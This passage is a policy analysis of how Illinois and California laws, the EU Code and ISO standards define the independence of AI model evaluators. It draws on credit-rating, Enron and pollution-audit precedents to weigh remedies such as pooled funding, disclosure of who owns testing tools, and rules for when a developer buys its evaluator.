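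None of the laws above requires AI evaluators to use these labels, but California's agency must consider existing standards and could adopt the labels. An insurer reading a report marked "Type C" would know that the tester's owner also makes AI models, but the label wouldn't imply that the work was worthless.

### How the rules apply to four arrangements

In the last row of the table, the buyer is the developer whose model the evaluator is testing. The table treats each arrangement as if the rule applied to it, although the Illinois law and AB 1405 cover compliance audits, not every test of a model.

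| Arrangement | Illinois (SB 315) | California IVOs (SB 813) | California audits (AB 1405) | EU Code | ISO/IEC 17020, Type A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary tests its parent's model | Not allowed | Fails the criterion | Not allowed | Not independent | No; Type B or C |
| Subsidiary tests a rival's model | Seems to be allowed | Unclear; a conflict of interest to manage | Probably not allowed | Unclear; no dependence on the rival | Probably not; Type C |
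| Independent evaluator uses the tested developer's tool | Silent | Silent on tools; heavy reliance may count | Silent | Silent on tools; heavy reliance may count | No specific rule; a risk to manage |
| Developer buys the evaluator midway | Unclear | State may suspend or end designation | Evaluator must stop | No longer independent; silent on unfinished work | No longer Type A |

Under all five rules, a subsidiary that tests its parent's model is not independent, but the rules differ on whether it can test a rival's. Under the Illinois wording, an OpenAI subsidiary could audit Anthropic, because neither has a financial interest in the other. Anthropic would not hire it in practice, but the gap would matter more if a regulator assigned the auditors. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an Ohio bill from December 2025 would address this gap by offering a voluntary licence only to organisations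 that can show independence from the AI industry as a whole.

Independence is hardest to judge when a developer buys its auditor during an audit. Under the Illinois rule, a developer "shall not retain" an auditor with a financial link to it. If "retain" means "hire", the rule applies only when the contract is signed, and an auditor bought three months later could finish the audit. If it means "keep", the developer has to find another auditor.

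Under AB 1405 the auditor would have to stop, but the state might not hear about the sale. Registered auditors have 90 days to report changes to their published details, which include their name, services and methods but not their owners. A designated IVO has to report changes in its funding and governance policies only once a year, so if it were sold the day after filing a report, its next one could be almost a year away. The press would probably notice if OpenAI bought METR, but might miss the sale of a ten-person firm.

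AB 1405 also forbids individual auditors from negotiating for a job with the client during an audit, but it has no matching rule for a company negotiating its own sale. A founder who expects a job as part of the deal would probably break that rule, but an investor who wants to sell its shares would not. The general ban on conflicts of interest might cover the investor, but it could be enforced only if someone knew about the talks.

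### Ownership of the tool

The Illinois and California laws and the EU Code's rules on outside evaluators do not address who owns the testing software, the test cases or the grader. An auditor in Illinois has to describe its methods, and an applicant in California has to list the benchmarks and technologies it plans to use. A California applicant that uses Promptfoo would therefore have to name it, but would not have to disclose that OpenAI owns it.

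An evaluator could own no shares in OpenAI, charge a fixed fee and publish freely, yet still test an OpenAI model with attacks and a grader that OpenAI controls. It would meet the independence rules in both states even though OpenAI helped determine the result.

The EU Code comes closest to dealing with this. Its definition rules out operational dependence on a developer's subsidiaries, which include OpenAI's Promptfoo. An evaluator that sometimes runs Promptfoo's free code isn't dependent in any ordinary sense, because it could easily switch to another tool. An evaluator whose tests need Promptfoo's hosted attacks might be dependent, because OpenAI could cut off its access. The Code also forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's express permission. If the evaluator used Promptfoo's servers for grading, an OpenAI subsidiary would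 receive those inputs and outputs. It is unclear whether accepting the tool's terms of service would count as express permission.

Adan and colleagues propose a definition of independence that covers tools. It requires an evaluator to be free from undue influence by the developer and by whoever provides the infrastructure, including the tools for running and scoring tests. One of their checks is whether the provider can withdraw a resource at will, as OpenAI could with Promptfoo's hosted service. This check would miss a lenient grader if the evaluator kept its own copy, because the provider couldn't withdraw the grader but it would still be lenient.

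A ban on developers' tools would go too far because it would exclude Microsoft's PyRIT from tests of Microsoft's models, even where it was the best tool. A capable evaluator can also use such a tool critically, as UK AISI did when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with a version of Petri.

### How payment affected credit ratings

The laws in Illinois and California let a developer choose and pay its own auditor, provided that the fee doesn't depend on the result. Credit rating agencies show why that condition may not be enough. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate securities built from home loans. The banks didn't control the agencies, but they could show a planned security to several of them and pay in full only those whose ratings they used, so an agency with strict standards could expect to lose business.

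The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities that received this rating that year, 83% were later downgraded. Payment was one cause, but the agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once.

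Better evidence about payment comes from the 1970s. Moody's was already charging the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared, though neither agency had changed owners. The increase was concentrated in bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

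Letting clients choose among evaluators can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of three rating agencies has a 20% chance of rating a bad security too highly, and their mistakes are independent. A bank that consults all three and publishes only the highest rating has a 49% chance of publishing one that is too high (1 − 0.8³).

The Illinois law partly prevents this, because a developer has to publish its auditor's report even if it is unfavorable. But the developer may choose a different auditor the following year, and every auditor knows that. The law also doesn't require developers to publish ordinary model evaluations, so a developer could quietly drop an evaluator whose results it disliked.

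### Remedies and their drawbacks

One remedy is to limit what else an evaluator may sell. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. A similar rule for AI could bar an evaluator from selling guardrails or training data to a developer it evaluates, or from running a consulting business built on that developer's models. Such a rule would probably have disqualified Faculty as Anthropic's evaluator, because Faculty's parent company does business with Anthropic.

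Such a limit would reduce an already small supply of evaluators. It could also stop the people who best understand a fault from helping to repair it. AB 1405 has a sensible compromise, in which the auditor may recommend a repair but may not audit a system it built. Neither rule would stop a developer from threatening to hire a different auditor.

Paying evaluators from a common fund would deal with that threat, as long as a separate body chose them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this approach in an experiment on pollution audits of 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and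 had some of the readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories they audited later cut pollution.

The result is encouraging, but the researchers changed several things at once, so the checks may have mattered as much as the fund. Chimney smoke is also fairly easy for a second engineer to remeasure, whereas two competent evaluators may disagree about what an AI model's answer means.

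Even with a fund, evaluators' income would still be concentrated by the usual measure. Suppose an evaluator earns $20 million a year, $8 million of it from OpenAI. If OpenAI leaves, the evaluator loses 40% of its income. If five developers instead pay equal amounts into a fund that provides all $20 million, each still supplies 20%, which is above the 10% or 15% that worries regulators in other fields. But no developer can withhold its share from an evaluator it dislikes.

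The body that runs the fund would then have considerable power. Developers might lobby it to choose lenient evaluators, or it might assign evaluators who lack the skills for a particular test. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The United States has had a similar body for financial auditors since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The proposed non-profit could also supervise the choice of AI evaluators, though developers would have just as much reason to lobby it.

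The easiest remedy is to require disclosure of who owns the tools. California's agency already has to ask applicants which technologies they use, and it could also ask who owns those technologies. Illinois could make an equally small change to its rule that, from 2027, the largest developers must file a statement identifying their major owners. It could require them to also list the testing companies they own or hold shares in.

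However, a reader who learns that OpenAI owns the tool still doesn't know whether it was lenient. The owner's name can also mislead, because an independent company's software may use an OpenAI model as its grader by default. The disclosure should therefore name the models that wrote the attacks and graded the answers, and report how often a second grader disagreed. An insurer could make some use of a sentence such as "a grader from another developer reached a different verdict on 4% of responses".

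The last remedy is for an evaluator to lose its designation when a developer buys it. SB 813 lets the state create such a rule, since conflicts of interest are among the grounds for suspension that the state must consider. An automatic rule would be easier to apply than a case-by-case decision, but it would make evaluation companies less valuable to buyers. Investors might then put less money into these companies, and there would be fewer evaluators.

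If an evaluator automatically lost its designation when a client bought it, a developer expecting a damaging report could escape it by buying the evaluator and starting again with another. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their records for ten years, but after the purchase the developer would own the company that kept them. To prevent this, the state could require an evaluator to announce serious sale talks with a client, stop work on that client's audit, and deposit its findings and records with the regulator before the sale closes. A new evaluator could then continue from the same evidence.
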